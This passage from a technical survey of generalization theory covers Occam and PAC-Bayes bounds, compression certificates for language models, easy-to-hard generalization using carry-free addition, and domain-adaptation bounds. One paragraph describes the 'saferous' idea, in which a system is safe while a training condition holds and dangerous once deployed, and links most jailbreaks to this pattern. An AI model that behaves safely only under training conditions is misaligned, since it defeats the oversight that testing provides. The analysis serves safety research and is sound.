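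They also calculated that, with 60,000 training examples, Catoni's bound can guarantee an error of 1.5% at 96.5% confidence only if the prior puts more than $5.3\times10^{-12}$ of its weight on rules with a training error below 1.65%. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a rule that labels every image at random has less than one chance in $10^{50000}$ of doing that well. Even a prior whose rules all sort the images perfectly into 20 groups, and guess only which digit each group shows, would put just $1.9\times10^{-20}$ of its weight on rules that accurate. To meet the requirement, the prior must contain a good deal of information about digits before any labels are used.

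For neural networks, researchers have often taken this knowledge from the data. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. They added random noise to the parameters and looked for networks that fitted the data even with as much noise as possible, since a more spread-out posterior can have a smaller KL divergence. Their bounds on MNIST were between 16% and 22%, for networks with an error rate of about 3%. Later work used part of the sample to build the prior and the rest to compute the bound, which brought the bound down to 2.79% for a test error of 2%.

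Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that bounds of this second kind explain much, because the prior is already a trained network and the posterior hardly moves from it. One could instead stop after training the prior and use the remaining examples as an ordinary test set. When they compared the two methods on fourteen published results, the ordinary test gave the better guarantee in thirteen. They think more highly of priors that use no data and favour compressible networks, but they credit the success of those priors to the idea of compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory.

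All these requirements concern error on the training distribution. Two priors with the same spread of training errors get the same best bound, even if one consists of rules that can carry when they add and the other of rules that cannot. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example of how much this leaves open. The inputs and answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and arithmetic wraps round at 19. The data show that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One rule that fits is $f_1(x)=x$. Another is

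$$f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

which sends 0 to 9 and disagrees with $f_1$ on each of the 16 inputs outside the data. Each rule belongs to a class of 361 similar rules, and a uniform prior over either class would lead to the same bound, as Pearl's remark about sets with the same number of rules implies.

### Certificates for language models

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, measured in *nats*. Guessing uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 14%.

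Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, bound this loss for *compute-optimal* models, which have about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. They compress the trained model by *quantization*, which rounds each parameter to a few bits, and give each compressed model a prior weight according to its length. All the posterior weight goes on one model, so this is an Occam bound adapted to text. With $\hat R$ for the training loss per token, it has the form

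$$\text{expected loss}\le\hat R+\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+\text{quantization gap}.$$

Here $V$ is the number of different tokens, and $\mathcal C$ is essentially the length of the compressed model in bits, times $\ln 2$, divided by the number of training tokens. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The term $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ accounts for mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which limits the loss on any single token. The quantization gap is the training loss that rounding adds.

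For a typical model rounded to three bits per parameter, Finzi and colleagues estimate that these terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of around 2, giving a guarantee of 3.8 nats, which is loose but far from vacuous. They also computed the bound with four-bit rounding for Pythia, an openly available family of models, and found that it improved as the models grew. They had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantize properly. The two biggest terms, $\mathcal C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$, did not shrink with model size, because the number of bits per training token stayed the same.

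Shrinking those terms requires a better way to compress large models. Quantization uses the same number of bits for each parameter however little the model has learned. An older method, *prequential coding*, sends the training data so that the receiver can repeat the training, but the message must then encode every random detail of the data. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems in *Requential Coding*.

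In their method, a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the *student*, and the same source of random numbers. The sender also has a second model, the *teacher*, which trains on real data. At each step, both copies of the student generate the same numbered list of possible training batches. The sender picks one so that the choice is equivalent to a random draw from the teacher, and transmits only its number. Both copies then train on that batch. The number takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two models make similar predictions. The receiver ends up with the trained student without ever having access to the teacher or the real data, so the total length of the messages serves as the student's description length.

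Sending a large model this way would take far too long, because the time needed to find a suitable batch grows exponentially with the KL divergence. But computing a bound requires only the length of the code, which Qiu and colleagues calculate by adding up the divergences during training.

Qiu and colleagues put this length into the bound of Finzi and colleagues and compared the result with an idealised four-bit quantization that loses no accuracy. For compute-optimal models, the new code needs close to one bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, going from four bits to one lowers $\mathcal C\ln V$ from 1.5 nats to 0.38 and $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ from 0.53 to 0.26. The new bound was tighter than the idealised one for these models, and it tightened further as they grew because the number of bits per parameter kept falling. Qiu and colleagues point out that if this trend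 continues, the certified gap between training loss and expected loss will eventually vanish.

The bound also improved with model size when the amount of data stayed fixed. Every model trained on 2 billion characters from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with each character treated as a token. As the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound on their loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character. When a model trained on the same 100 million tokens several times over, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass.

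### Which cases the certificates cover

Tokens in a text depend on one another, so these bounds cannot treat them as independent draws from one distribution. Finzi and colleagues instead keep every context in the training text fixed and imagine redrawing only the next token. Their bound limits the model's average loss on those redrawn tokens. It does not cover new documents, even ones from the Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models trained. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from next tokens in training contexts to whole sequences is not yet understood. Earlier bounds did cover new documents by counting each document as one example. But there are far fewer documents than tokens, so the models had to be compressed by a factor of more than 100, which severely hurt their performance.

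The theorem Qiu and colleagues use has the same restriction, although they describe their result as a bound on expected loss on real test data. The theorem averages over the contexts in the teacher's training data, which came from OpenWebText, a larger web collection called FineWeb, or CIFAR-5M, a set of small images turned into sequences of pixels. The bound also applies to the student with some random guessing mixed in, not to the teacher.

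Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that a guarantee for a compressed model may reveal little about the original. Their own method, which is not PAC-Bayesian, divides the possible inputs into regions and uses the number of training examples in each. It gave non-vacuous bounds for 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 600 million parameters, including an error bound of 30% for a network with a validation error of 20%. These bounds apply to new photographs from the same distribution as the training set, ImageNet. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes methods to language models that evaluate answers.

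Suppose a language model trains on text in which no sum needs a carry. The certificate counts the model's expected loss on whatever follows "352 + 416 =", which is one of the training contexts. Because "357 + 416 =" needs a carry, it is not a training context, and the certificate is the same whether the model continues with 773, which is correct, or with 763, which omits the carry.

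## A short rule that is right on every easy case and wrong on every hard one

A learner that prefers short rules can choose the wrong one. For example, it can choose a rule for adding whole numbers that doesn't carry instead of one that does.

Number the columns from right to left, starting at 0, and write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the two digits in column $i$. Rule A is the school method. It keeps track of a carry $c_i$, which starts at $c_0=0$, and in each column it computes

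$$s_i=(a_i+b_i+c_i)\bmod 10,\qquad c_{i+1}=\left\lfloor\frac{a_i+b_i+c_i}{10}\right\rfloor.$$

Here "mod 10" keeps the last digit and the brackets round down. If a one is left over after the last column, A writes it in front. Rule B treats each column separately:

$$s_i=(a_i+b_i)\bmod 10.$$

Whenever the two digits in column $i$ add up to ten or more, B loses a one that belongs in the next column, where it is worth $10^{i+1}$. Its answer therefore falls short of the correct sum by exactly

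$$\sum_{i:\,a_i+b_i\ge 10}10^{\,i+1}.$$

In an easy problem, no column meets the condition under the sum, so the shortfall is zero and B agrees with A. In a hard problem, the first carry must come from a column's own two digits, so at least one column meets the condition and the shortfall is at least ten. For 357 + 416, B gives 763 instead of 773, and for 600 + 700 it gives 300 because it drops the leading 1. B's true error is therefore 0% under the easy distribution and 100% under the hard one, whatever the length of the numbers.

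B needs no carry variable, so it is shorter than A in any language that describes addition digit by digit. Suppose that A takes 160 bits and B takes 120, and that the sample has 10,000 easy problems. With $\delta=0.01$, the Occam bounds are

$$\text{A: }\frac{160\ln 2+\ln 100}{10{,}000}\approx 1.2\%,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{120\ln 2+\ln 100}{10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

Both upper bounds on error are correct, since both rules are perfect on easy problems, but B, the rule that can't carry, has the lower bound. If nothing shorter fits the sample, a learner that minimises length returns B.

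More easy data never corrects this choice. With a million examples, the bounds fall to 0.012% for A and 0.009% for B. Minimum description length also selects B, because B is shorter and neither rule needs corrections. A PAC-Bayes learner with prior weights $2^{-|h|}$ initially gives B about a trillion ($2^{40}$) times the weight of A, and the ratio stays the same because neither rule makes a training mistake. Held-out easy problems don't help either, because both rules score 100% on them. One correctly labelled problem with a carry would rule out B, but the imaginary labeller can't provide one because it has never learned to carry.

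Suppose a ceiling on hard error depended only on a rule's length, its training error and the number of easy examples. It would have to be 100%, and therefore uninformative, for any 120-bit rule that fits the whole sample, because B is such a rule and is wrong on every hard case. If the ceiling rises with rule length, as in the Occam bound, it would have to be 100% for A too.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a similar example. The inputs are the 16 four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, and the correct answer is always the first bit. A learner sees the answers for the first eight strings, which are all 0, and picks the simplest function that fits them. That function is probably "always answer 0", which is wrong on all eight remaining strings. The correct rule is also simple, but the learner would pass over it because an even simpler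 rule fits the answers it has seen. Lattimore and Hutter add that with so few inputs the outcome can depend on the language used to measure simplicity, though they expect this dependence to disappear with more than a thousand inputs.

### Attaching any behaviour to the hard cases

Addition happens to have a natural rule that goes wrong on every hard problem. One can also build such rules to order, for any task. Take a rule $e$ that is right on easy problems, any other rule $g$, and a test $t$ that tells hard problems from easy ones, and join them:

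$$h(x)=\begin{cases}e(x)&\text{if } t \text{ classifies } x \text{ as easy},\\ g(x)&\text{if } t \text{ classifies } x \text{ as hard}.\end{cases}$$

In a code where no string is the beginning of another, we can write the descriptions of $t$, $e$ and $g$ one after the other without marking where each ends. The joined rule therefore takes $|e|+|t|+|g|+c$ bits, where $c$ is the small cost of "if" and "otherwise". It agrees with $e$ on every easy problem, so every easy sample that fits $e$ also fits $h$. Its Occam bound is higher than that of $e$ by only

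$$\frac{(|t|+|g|+c)\ln 2}{n}.$$

For example, let $e$ be rule A. The test asks whether the digits in any column add up to ten or more, which we suppose takes 60 bits. On hard problems the joined rule answers 0, which takes another 15 bits, and joining the parts takes 5. The three rules then compare as follows for 10,000 easy examples:

| Rule | Bits | Bound on easy error | True easy error | True hard error |
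|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: add each column separately | 120 | 0.9% | 0% | 100% |
| A: add with carries | 160 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A, but answer 0 if any column carries | 240 | 1.7% | 0% | 100% |

The 80 extra bits raise the bound by 0.55 percentage points. A larger sample allows a more elaborate $g$. With a million examples, $g$ could be a program of 8,000 bits, about a thousand characters, and the bound would still be below 0.6%. That program could compute the correct sums, the correct sums plus one, or something unrelated to addition.

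The joined rule can test for any feature that is absent from all the training problems and present in all the later ones, not just difficulty. Goodman's "grue", which tests the date, is an earlier example, as is the rule that swaps cats and dogs when a pixel turns yellow. Ebtekar and colleagues adapt Goodman's puzzle to AI safety with the word "saferous", which means safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training and lapses once the system is in use, training the system on safe responses also trains it on saferous ones. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by introducing a condition of this kind.

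### Counting the functions that fit

Ebtekar and colleagues count the ways to fill in the hard cases. Suppose there are $N$ possible inputs and $K$ possible answers, and the training data give the right answers for $m$ of the inputs. A function that fits the data can take any of the $K$ answers at each of the other $N-m$ inputs, so $K^{N-m}$ functions fit. If we fix the answer at one unseen input, $K^{N-m-1}$ of these functions remain, whichever answer we choose. Each answer is therefore equally common among the functions that fit.

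In their example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, $19^{16}$ functions, or about 288 quintillion, match the three known values. About 15 quintillion of them send 0 to 0, exactly as many send 0 to 9, and the count is the same for every other number in the range.

We can do the same for single-digit addition, which has 55 easy problems and 45 hard ones, if we allow any answer from 0 to 18. Even if the learner has seen all 55 easy problems, $19^{45}$ functions (about $3.5\times10^{57}$) fit them. Exactly one of these functions is right on every hard problem, and about 9% are wrong on all 45. Averaged over all the functions that fit, the error on the hard problems is $18/19$, or about 95%, the same as random guessing.

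This result builds on David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), he studied *off-training-set error*, the error on inputs outside the training sample. If we average over all functions that could be the correct one and count every mistake equally, every learning method has the same off-training-set error. Wolpert concluded that low training error, a small VC dimension and a large sample, even together, do not make low off-training-set error likely.

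Wolpert's result is consistent with the guarantees of learning theory because the two average over different things. A standard bound fixes the correct function and averages over the samples one might draw, while Wolpert fixes the sample and averages over the functions that might have produced it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that deriving a claim about off-training-set error from the standard bounds requires an assumption about which functions are likely, however large the set of inputs. The Occam bound would also remain true if the correct function were a typical member of the full list. The function's answers would have no pattern, so almost certainly no short rule would fit a large sample, and there would be no short consistent rule to apply the bound to.

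Baxter (1999), in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*, objected that Wolpert's theorem covers very little of practical interest. If the test distribution is fixed in advance, the theorem applies only when that distribution shares no inputs with the training distribution. Baxter thought this an unlikely way to use machine learning, since nobody would train a network to recognise faces by showing it handwritten characters. The easy and hard distributions in carry-free addition also share no inputs, by design, but this setup is more sensible than Baxter's example because people expect the answers to easy and hard problems to be related. The count does not reflect any such relation, because it includes every function whose hard answers have nothing to do with its easy ones.

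### The reply that joined rules are longer

A natural reply is that these functions should not all get equal weight. A joined rule is a complete rule for easy problems plus a test and a second behaviour, so removing the additions always gives a shorter rule that fits just as well. With prior weights $2^{-|h|}$, rule A outweighs the 240-bit joined rule by a factor of $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$. Lattimore and Hutter reject the uniform average for a related reason. If all functions were equally likely, then even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one.

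Experiments suggest that joined rules are more complex for neural networks too. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to copy points in three-dimensional space. All the training points lay near four corners of a cube, but the network reliably copied points near the other four as well. Ge and colleagues then trained about 110 more networks on the same task, but with altered answers near those other corners, such as random shifts or swapped corners. The networks that learned altered answers consistently had a larger sum of squared weights, which is Ge and colleagues' measure of complexity.

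This rules out the joined rule, but not rule B. Rule B is rule A without the part that easy problems never use, so it contains no test for difficulty and no special clause for hard problems. Whenever the correct method has a part that easy cases don't use, removing that part shortens the rule without lowering training accuracy, so a preference for short rules favours removing it. The copying task has no such part, because all three coordinates vary in the training data and copying works the same way at every corner. The task therefore shows that a network can avoid needless additions, but it does not test whether a network would keep a part it never needed in training.

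Which rule is shorter depends on the language we write them in. In a language with whole-number addition built in, A is just "x + y" and B needs a loop over the columns, so a learner that minimises length would return A. But the bound gives no reason to choose that language over the other. Whoever chose it would have to know already that real addition carries, or be lucky. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because we can always design a code that gives the favoured rules the shortest strings.

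In a 2026 paper on trading training accuracy for simplicity, Sterkenburg discusses a similar argument by the philosopher John Norton. Norton argues that a description's length is a guide to the truth only if someone chose the language so that true claims come out short, which would make a preference for simplicity a disguised claim about the world. Sterkenburg disagrees and defends the preference as a strategy. A learner can start with simple classes of rules and move to more complex ones as the data require, and its guarantees hold whether or not the truth is simple.

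The strategy is sound when the learner trains and works on the same distribution. If a rule that is too simple makes frequent mistakes there, those mistakes show up in the sample, and the learner moves on to something more complex. B's mistakes never show up, however many easy problems the learner sees, so it has no reason to move on. Sterkenburg's defence therefore doesn't extend to hard cases, and Norton's point applies fully to them. Anyone who trusts the shortest rule on hard problems is assuming that the correct rule is the shortest one that fits the easy cases in the chosen language. That is a claim about the world, and the bound neither includes nor proves it, since the bound holds even when the claim is false, as it is for B. Wolpert made the general point in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that anyone who fits a function to data and uses it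 on new inputs is implicitly assuming something about the physical universe.

Scientists have often found that simple rules carry over to new cases, but this experience is evidence about the next case only if we assume that new problems resemble old ones. Ebtekar and colleagues show this by treating a series of learning problems as one large problem and applying their counting argument to it. Even if we knew the correct function for every past problem in full, every possible function would be equally common as the answer to the next one. Most people are willing to assume the resemblance, often with good reason, but those reasons come from outside the theorem. The supervisor of a system that is more capable than people also has less experience to draw on, because the relevant experience must include hard problems whose answers somebody eventually found out.

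### No guarantee is different from certain failure

These arguments show that a good score and a low bound on easy problems are compatible with any error rate on hard ones, from 0% to 100%. They do not imply that a model trained on easy cases will fail on hard ones. A learner that uses a different code, or searches the rules in a different order, might well return A. The bound would then be 1.2% instead of 0.9%, and the user could not tell from either number whether the rule can carry.

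The average hard error of 95% is not a forecast either, unless one believes that all functions are equally likely. Wolpert says that he does not recommend this belief and that he uses the uniform average to compare learning methods. One of his comparisons concerns *cross-validation*, which chooses the method that does best on data held back from training. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the method that does worst on that data works just as well. Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would do that. Nearly everyone accepts the assumption behind cross-validation, although no one has stated it precisely. People can therefore have good reasons for confidence without a proof, as long as they don't mistake those reasons for one.

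Trained models have both succeeded and failed where the bounds guaranteed little or nothing. Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of large or small circles, colored red or blue, on a light or dark background. The 200,000 training pictures covered only four of the eight combinations. The model also produced accurate pictures of the other four, even though no Occam or PAC-Bayes bound for the training distribution covers them.

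*Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) reports arithmetic failures in a type of network designed to learn algorithms from examples, although the training data in most of the experiments included some carries. One model had an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit problems but failed much more often on numbers that required carrying over many steps. Such numbers are rare in random data because a column that would not carry by itself passes on an incoming carry only if its two digits add up to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten. Each further step is therefore about ten times rarer than the last, so a low average error can easily hide failures on long carries. Most of the models trained on decimal addition became unreliable after about six steps.

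These networks had not learned rule B, which fails at the first carry. The networks in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), which trained on shorter numbers and then had to add 20-digit ones, had not learned it either. Almost all their failures came on sums with at least three carries, including two in a row, and the wrong answers usually had only a few incorrect digits, mostly at the front. The networks in *Shattered Compositionality*, which handled difficult carries better, had trained on sums of random numbers from 0 to 999. Most such sums contain a carry, so a rule like B would have failed on most of their training data.

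## When hard cases overlap with the training data

Rule B, which adds without carrying, goes undetected only because no training problem has a carry. Suppose instead that a fraction $p$ of the training problems are hard and that someone has labelled those correctly too. The training distribution is then a mixture:

$$D_{\text{train}}=(1-p)\,D_{\text{easy}}+p\,D_{\text{hard}}.$$

Mistakes on hard problems contribute $p\,L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)$ to a rule's error under this mixture, and mistakes on easy problems can only add to that. So

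$$L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)\le\frac{L_{D_{\text{train}}}(h)}{p}.$$

Dividing any Occam or PAC-Bayes bound for the mixture by $p$ therefore gives a bound for hard problems, but this bound is loose when $p$ is small. For example, a 160-bit rule that fits 10,000 examples has an error bound of 1.155% on the mixture. If one training problem in a thousand is hard, dividing by 0.001 gives a vacuous bound of 1,155% on hard problems. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% on hard problems would require an overall bound of 0.005%, which takes about 2.3 million examples.

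Roughly 2,300 of those examples would be hard. A sample of only 2,300 hard problems would give the same 5% guarantee, so the easy examples add nothing to it. They are worth collecting for this purpose only if nobody can identify the hard problems in advance. The labels on the hard problems must also be correct, because if the labeller works them out without carrying, B fits every one.

Training data exposes a rule that is wrong on every hard problem much sooner than one that is wrong on only a few. With $p=0.001$, a rule that is wrong on every hard problem fits all of 10,000 examples with probability $0.999^{10{,}000}\approx e^{-10}$, or about one in 22,000. For a rule that is wrong on only 5% of hard problems, the probability is 61%. These figures apply to a single rule chosen in advance, such as B. We need about 115,500 examples to be 99% sure that no consistent 160-bit rule is wrong on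 every hard problem, which is a twentieth of the number needed for the 5% guarantee.

The bound is weaker for rarer kinds of hard problem. In random sums, each additional step in a long carry makes it about ten times rarer, so the upper bound on error for sums with carries that long rises about tenfold.

### Density ratios and weight ratios

The same reasoning works when the training distribution is not a simple mixture. The *density ratio* $w(x)=D_{\text{hard}}(x)/D_{\text{train}}(x)$ compares how likely a problem is under the hard distribution with how likely it is in training. If this ratio never exceeds $W$, a rule's error on the hard distribution is at most $W$ times its error on the training distribution. For the mixture, $W$ is at most $1/p$.

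A learner that knows the ratios can use them during training, by counting a mistake on $x$ as $w(x)$ mistakes. This is *importance weighting*, and on average it gives exactly the hard error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{train}}}\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq f(x)]\bigr]=L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h).$$

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes bounds on how much worse an importance-weighted learner does than the best available rule. The bounds depend on the Rényi divergence between the training and target distributions, which grows with the size of the weights. Large weights make the estimate unreliable. If no problem is both easy and hard, and hard problems make up a fraction $p=0.001$ of the training data, about ten of 10,000 examples get a weight of 1,000 each and the rest get a weight of zero.

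A single hard problem that cannot occur in training makes $W$ infinite, even if that problem hardly ever comes up in use. Aaronson and colleagues use a more forgiving measure, the *weight ratio*, which Shai Ben-David, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ruth Urner defined in 2012. It ignores any set of problems whose probability in use is below the error $\epsilon$ that we are prepared to accept:

$$\rho(\epsilon)=\inf_{E:\,D_{\text{hard}}(E)\ge\epsilon}\frac{D_{\text{train}}(E)}{D_{\text{hard}}(E)}.$$

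Here $E$ ranges over sets of problems. If $\rho(\epsilon)$ is 0.001, every set with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use is at least a thousandth as probable in training as in use.

Their first theorem follows in two steps. Suppose a rule's hard error is at least $\epsilon$. The problems it gets wrong then form a set with probability at least $\epsilon$ in use, so they have probability at least $\epsilon\rho(\epsilon)$ in training. A rule with that much training-distribution error is unlikely to fit a large sample, by the ordinary argument. Aaronson and colleagues state the result with the VC dimension. With description length in its place, every consistent rule of length $|h|$ has a hard error below $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, once

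$$n>\frac{|h|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon\,\rho(\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose 4% of hard problems never occur in training, while the rest occur there with a thousandth of their probability in use. The density ratio is infinite. But any set with probability 5% in use must get at least 1 percentage point of that from problems that do occur in training, so the weight ratio at 5% is $0.001\times 0.01/0.05=0.0002$. The 5% guarantee is therefore still possible, but the 160-bit rule needs 11.6 million examples for it.

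When the training data contains no hard problems, we can take $E$ to be the set of all hard problems. Its probability is 1 in use and 0 in training, so $\rho(\epsilon)=0$ and no sample is large enough. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out most of the cases people care about, and then give a theorem that can cover inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Matching only the features that matter

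Many differences between training and use don't affect the right answer. For example, the colour of the top-left pixel doesn't change whether a photograph shows a cat. Aaronson and colleagues prove theorems about yes-or-no questions in which each input is a list of features. They call a rule *k-sparse* if its answer depends on at most $k$ of those features.

Suppose the learned rule $h$ and the true rule $f$ are both $k$-sparse, and let $F$ be the set of at most $2k$ features that at least one of them uses. Whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $F$. So if those features have the same joint distribution in training and in use, $h$ has the same error in both, no matter how the other features change.

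The match need not be exact. If the weight ratio for the features in $F$ is at least $r$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every consistent $k$-sparse rule has an error of at most $\epsilon$ in use, provided that

$$n\ge C\,\frac{v+k\log m}{r\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta r\epsilon}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $v$ is the VC dimension of the rules the learner may apply to any $k$ chosen features, and $C$ is a constant. The term $k\log m$ comes from searching for the right features. It grows slowly with $m$, only doubling when the number of features goes from a thousand to a million.

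The features used by the learned rule must have the same distribution in training and in use, along with those used by the true rule. Aaronson and colleagues show this with an abstract version of their cats and dogs example, in which two features are each 0 or 1. The right answer is always $x_1$, and $x_2$ is 0 throughout training. The learner returns $x_1\oplus x_2$ (exclusive or, "XOR"), which is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. This rule makes no errors while $x_2=0$, but it is wrong every time if $x_2$ is always 1 in use. The distribution of the pair has then changed, even if the distribution of $x_1$ has not. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for this rule, though it does for the rule $x_1$, which fits the same training sample.

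The overlap must also hold for the joint distribution of the features, not just for each feature separately. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coins that always land the same way in training and opposite ways in use. A rule that copies $x_2$ when the right answer is $x_1$ will always be right in training and always wrong in use, even though each coin still lands heads half the time.

Limiting rules to one feature excludes the XOR rule and "grue", which also depends on the date, but not the rule that copies the wrong coin. Goodman's objection about vocabulary applies here to the choice of features. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this by extending their theorems to rules that depend on a few linear combinations of features, so that rotating the coordinates makes no difference, but rotations do not include nonlinear redefinitions such as "grue". A class of such rules can have an infinite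 VC dimension, even when every rule applies the same square wave to its chosen combination. For a broad family that includes networks built from piecewise polynomial units, however, they prove a finite upper bound on the VC dimension that grows linearly with the number of features.

Aaronson and colleagues also ran an experiment on US census data. They trained models on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year, and tested them on 58,797 Texans. They varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 columns of data a model uses. On Californians held back from training, accuracy levelled off at about 87.6% as the number of columns rose. On Texans, it peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. The models that used more columns also used ones whose distributions differed more between the two states. The researchers present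 this only as an association, since they compared the columns one at a time and do not know which ones the true rule uses.

Easy-to-hard generalization depends on whether difficulty is a feature that neither the true rule nor the learned rule uses. Sometimes it is, as when a labeller with poor eyesight can label only the additions printed in large type. If the digits have the same distribution in large and small print and the learned rule ignores type size, the guarantee applies in full to small print.

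It fails for carries because the true rule uses the digits, and pairs such as 7 and 6 never occur in the same column of an easy problem. Even the last digit of the answer is not guaranteed to be correct. Rules A and B both get it right, but another rule that uses only the last column's two digits could give any output for 7 and 6, and about 45% of hard ten-digit problems carry in that column. More generally, if a problem is hard because it needs a step that easy problems don't, the right answer depends on whatever feature makes that step necessary. That feature then belongs to $F$, and its distribution has changed.

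A supervisor needs the hard problems, but not their answers, to check the condition. The supervisor can compare the distribution of the features that the learned rule uses in the hard problems with their distribution in the training data. But $F$ also includes the true rule's features, which the supervisor may not know. The safe approach is to compare the distribution of every combination of features that might matter. If any of these distributions differ, the assurance no longer holds.

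### Discrepancy and the best joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound that requires no list of features. They write of a "source" domain with plentiful labels and a "target" domain with few or none, which here are the easy and hard distributions. Fix a class $H$ of rules. The *discrepancy* is the largest change, from one distribution to the other, in how often two rules of the class disagree:

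$$\Delta=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_{D_{\text{hard}}}[h\neq h']-\Pr_{D_{\text{easy}}}[h\neq h']\right|.$$

The *best joint error* $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of easy and hard error that any single rule in $H$ achieves. Every rule in the class then satisfies

$$L_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h)\le L_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h)+\Delta+\lambda.$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. When $h$ errs on a hard problem, either it disagrees with $h^*$ or $h^*$ errs too. So the hard error of $h$ is at most its rate of disagreement with $h^*$ on hard problems, plus the hard error of $h^*$. Moving from hard to easy problems changes the rate of disagreement by at most $\Delta$. On easy problems, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their easy errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

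For the two addition rules, the result depends on which of them the class contains:

| Rules in the class | Discrepancy | Best joint error | Bound on hard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| A only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With both rules in the class, the error bound is 100% even for A, which makes no mistakes. Removing B lowers the bound to zero, but only someone who understands carries would know to remove B rather than A.

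Estimating the discrepancy requires no labels on hard problems. Ben-David and colleagues show that, if the class has a finite VC dimension, one can estimate it by training a classifier to tell unlabelled easy problems from unlabelled hard ones. Finding the best such classifier is usually intractable, so in practice people approximate it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring the best joint error, by contrast, usually requires at least some labelled data from the target domain, which here means the hard problems. The last two rows of the table show why. Both classes have zero easy error and zero discrepancy, so without labels on hard problems one can't tell whether the bound is 0% or 100%.

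A supervisor can set $\lambda$ to zero by assuming that the class contains the correct rule, but the discrepancy $\Delta$ can still make the bound uninformative. If the class contains joined rules, which behave one way on easy problems and another way on hard ones, $\Delta$ is 100% whenever a rule can tell the two kinds apart. Aaronson and colleagues criticise discrepancy bounds for this reason. Changing the colour of a single pixel can maximise the discrepancy, although nobody would expect it to make a real classifier of cats and dogs fail.

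*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) builds on a method by Rosenfeld and Garg that replaces the worst pair in the class with something easier to find. The method trains a "critic" to agree with the trained rule on labelled-domain inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. The critic's extra disagreement gives the bound, assuming the true rule would not disagree more. *ODD* tightens these bounds by discounting disagreement on inputs that a classifier can't confidently assign to either domain. Its bounds remained reliable on a range of benchmarks. But if the classifier can always tell hard problems from easy ones, there is nothing to discount, and a flexible enough critic will disagree with the trained rule on every hard problem.

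### The PAC-Bayes version

Germain and colleagues adapted this approach to weightings over rules in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) and earlier work. Their bound rests on an identity for yes-or-no questions. Draw two rules independently from the posterior $Q$ and give them the same problem. Exactly one of them is wrong precisely when they disagree. The average error is therefore half the probability $d_D(Q)$ that they disagree plus the probability $e_D(Q)$ that both are wrong:

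$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L_D(h)]=\tfrac12\,d_D(Q)+e_D(Q).$$

Applying this to both distributions and adding McAllester's bound for the easy one gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $Q$,

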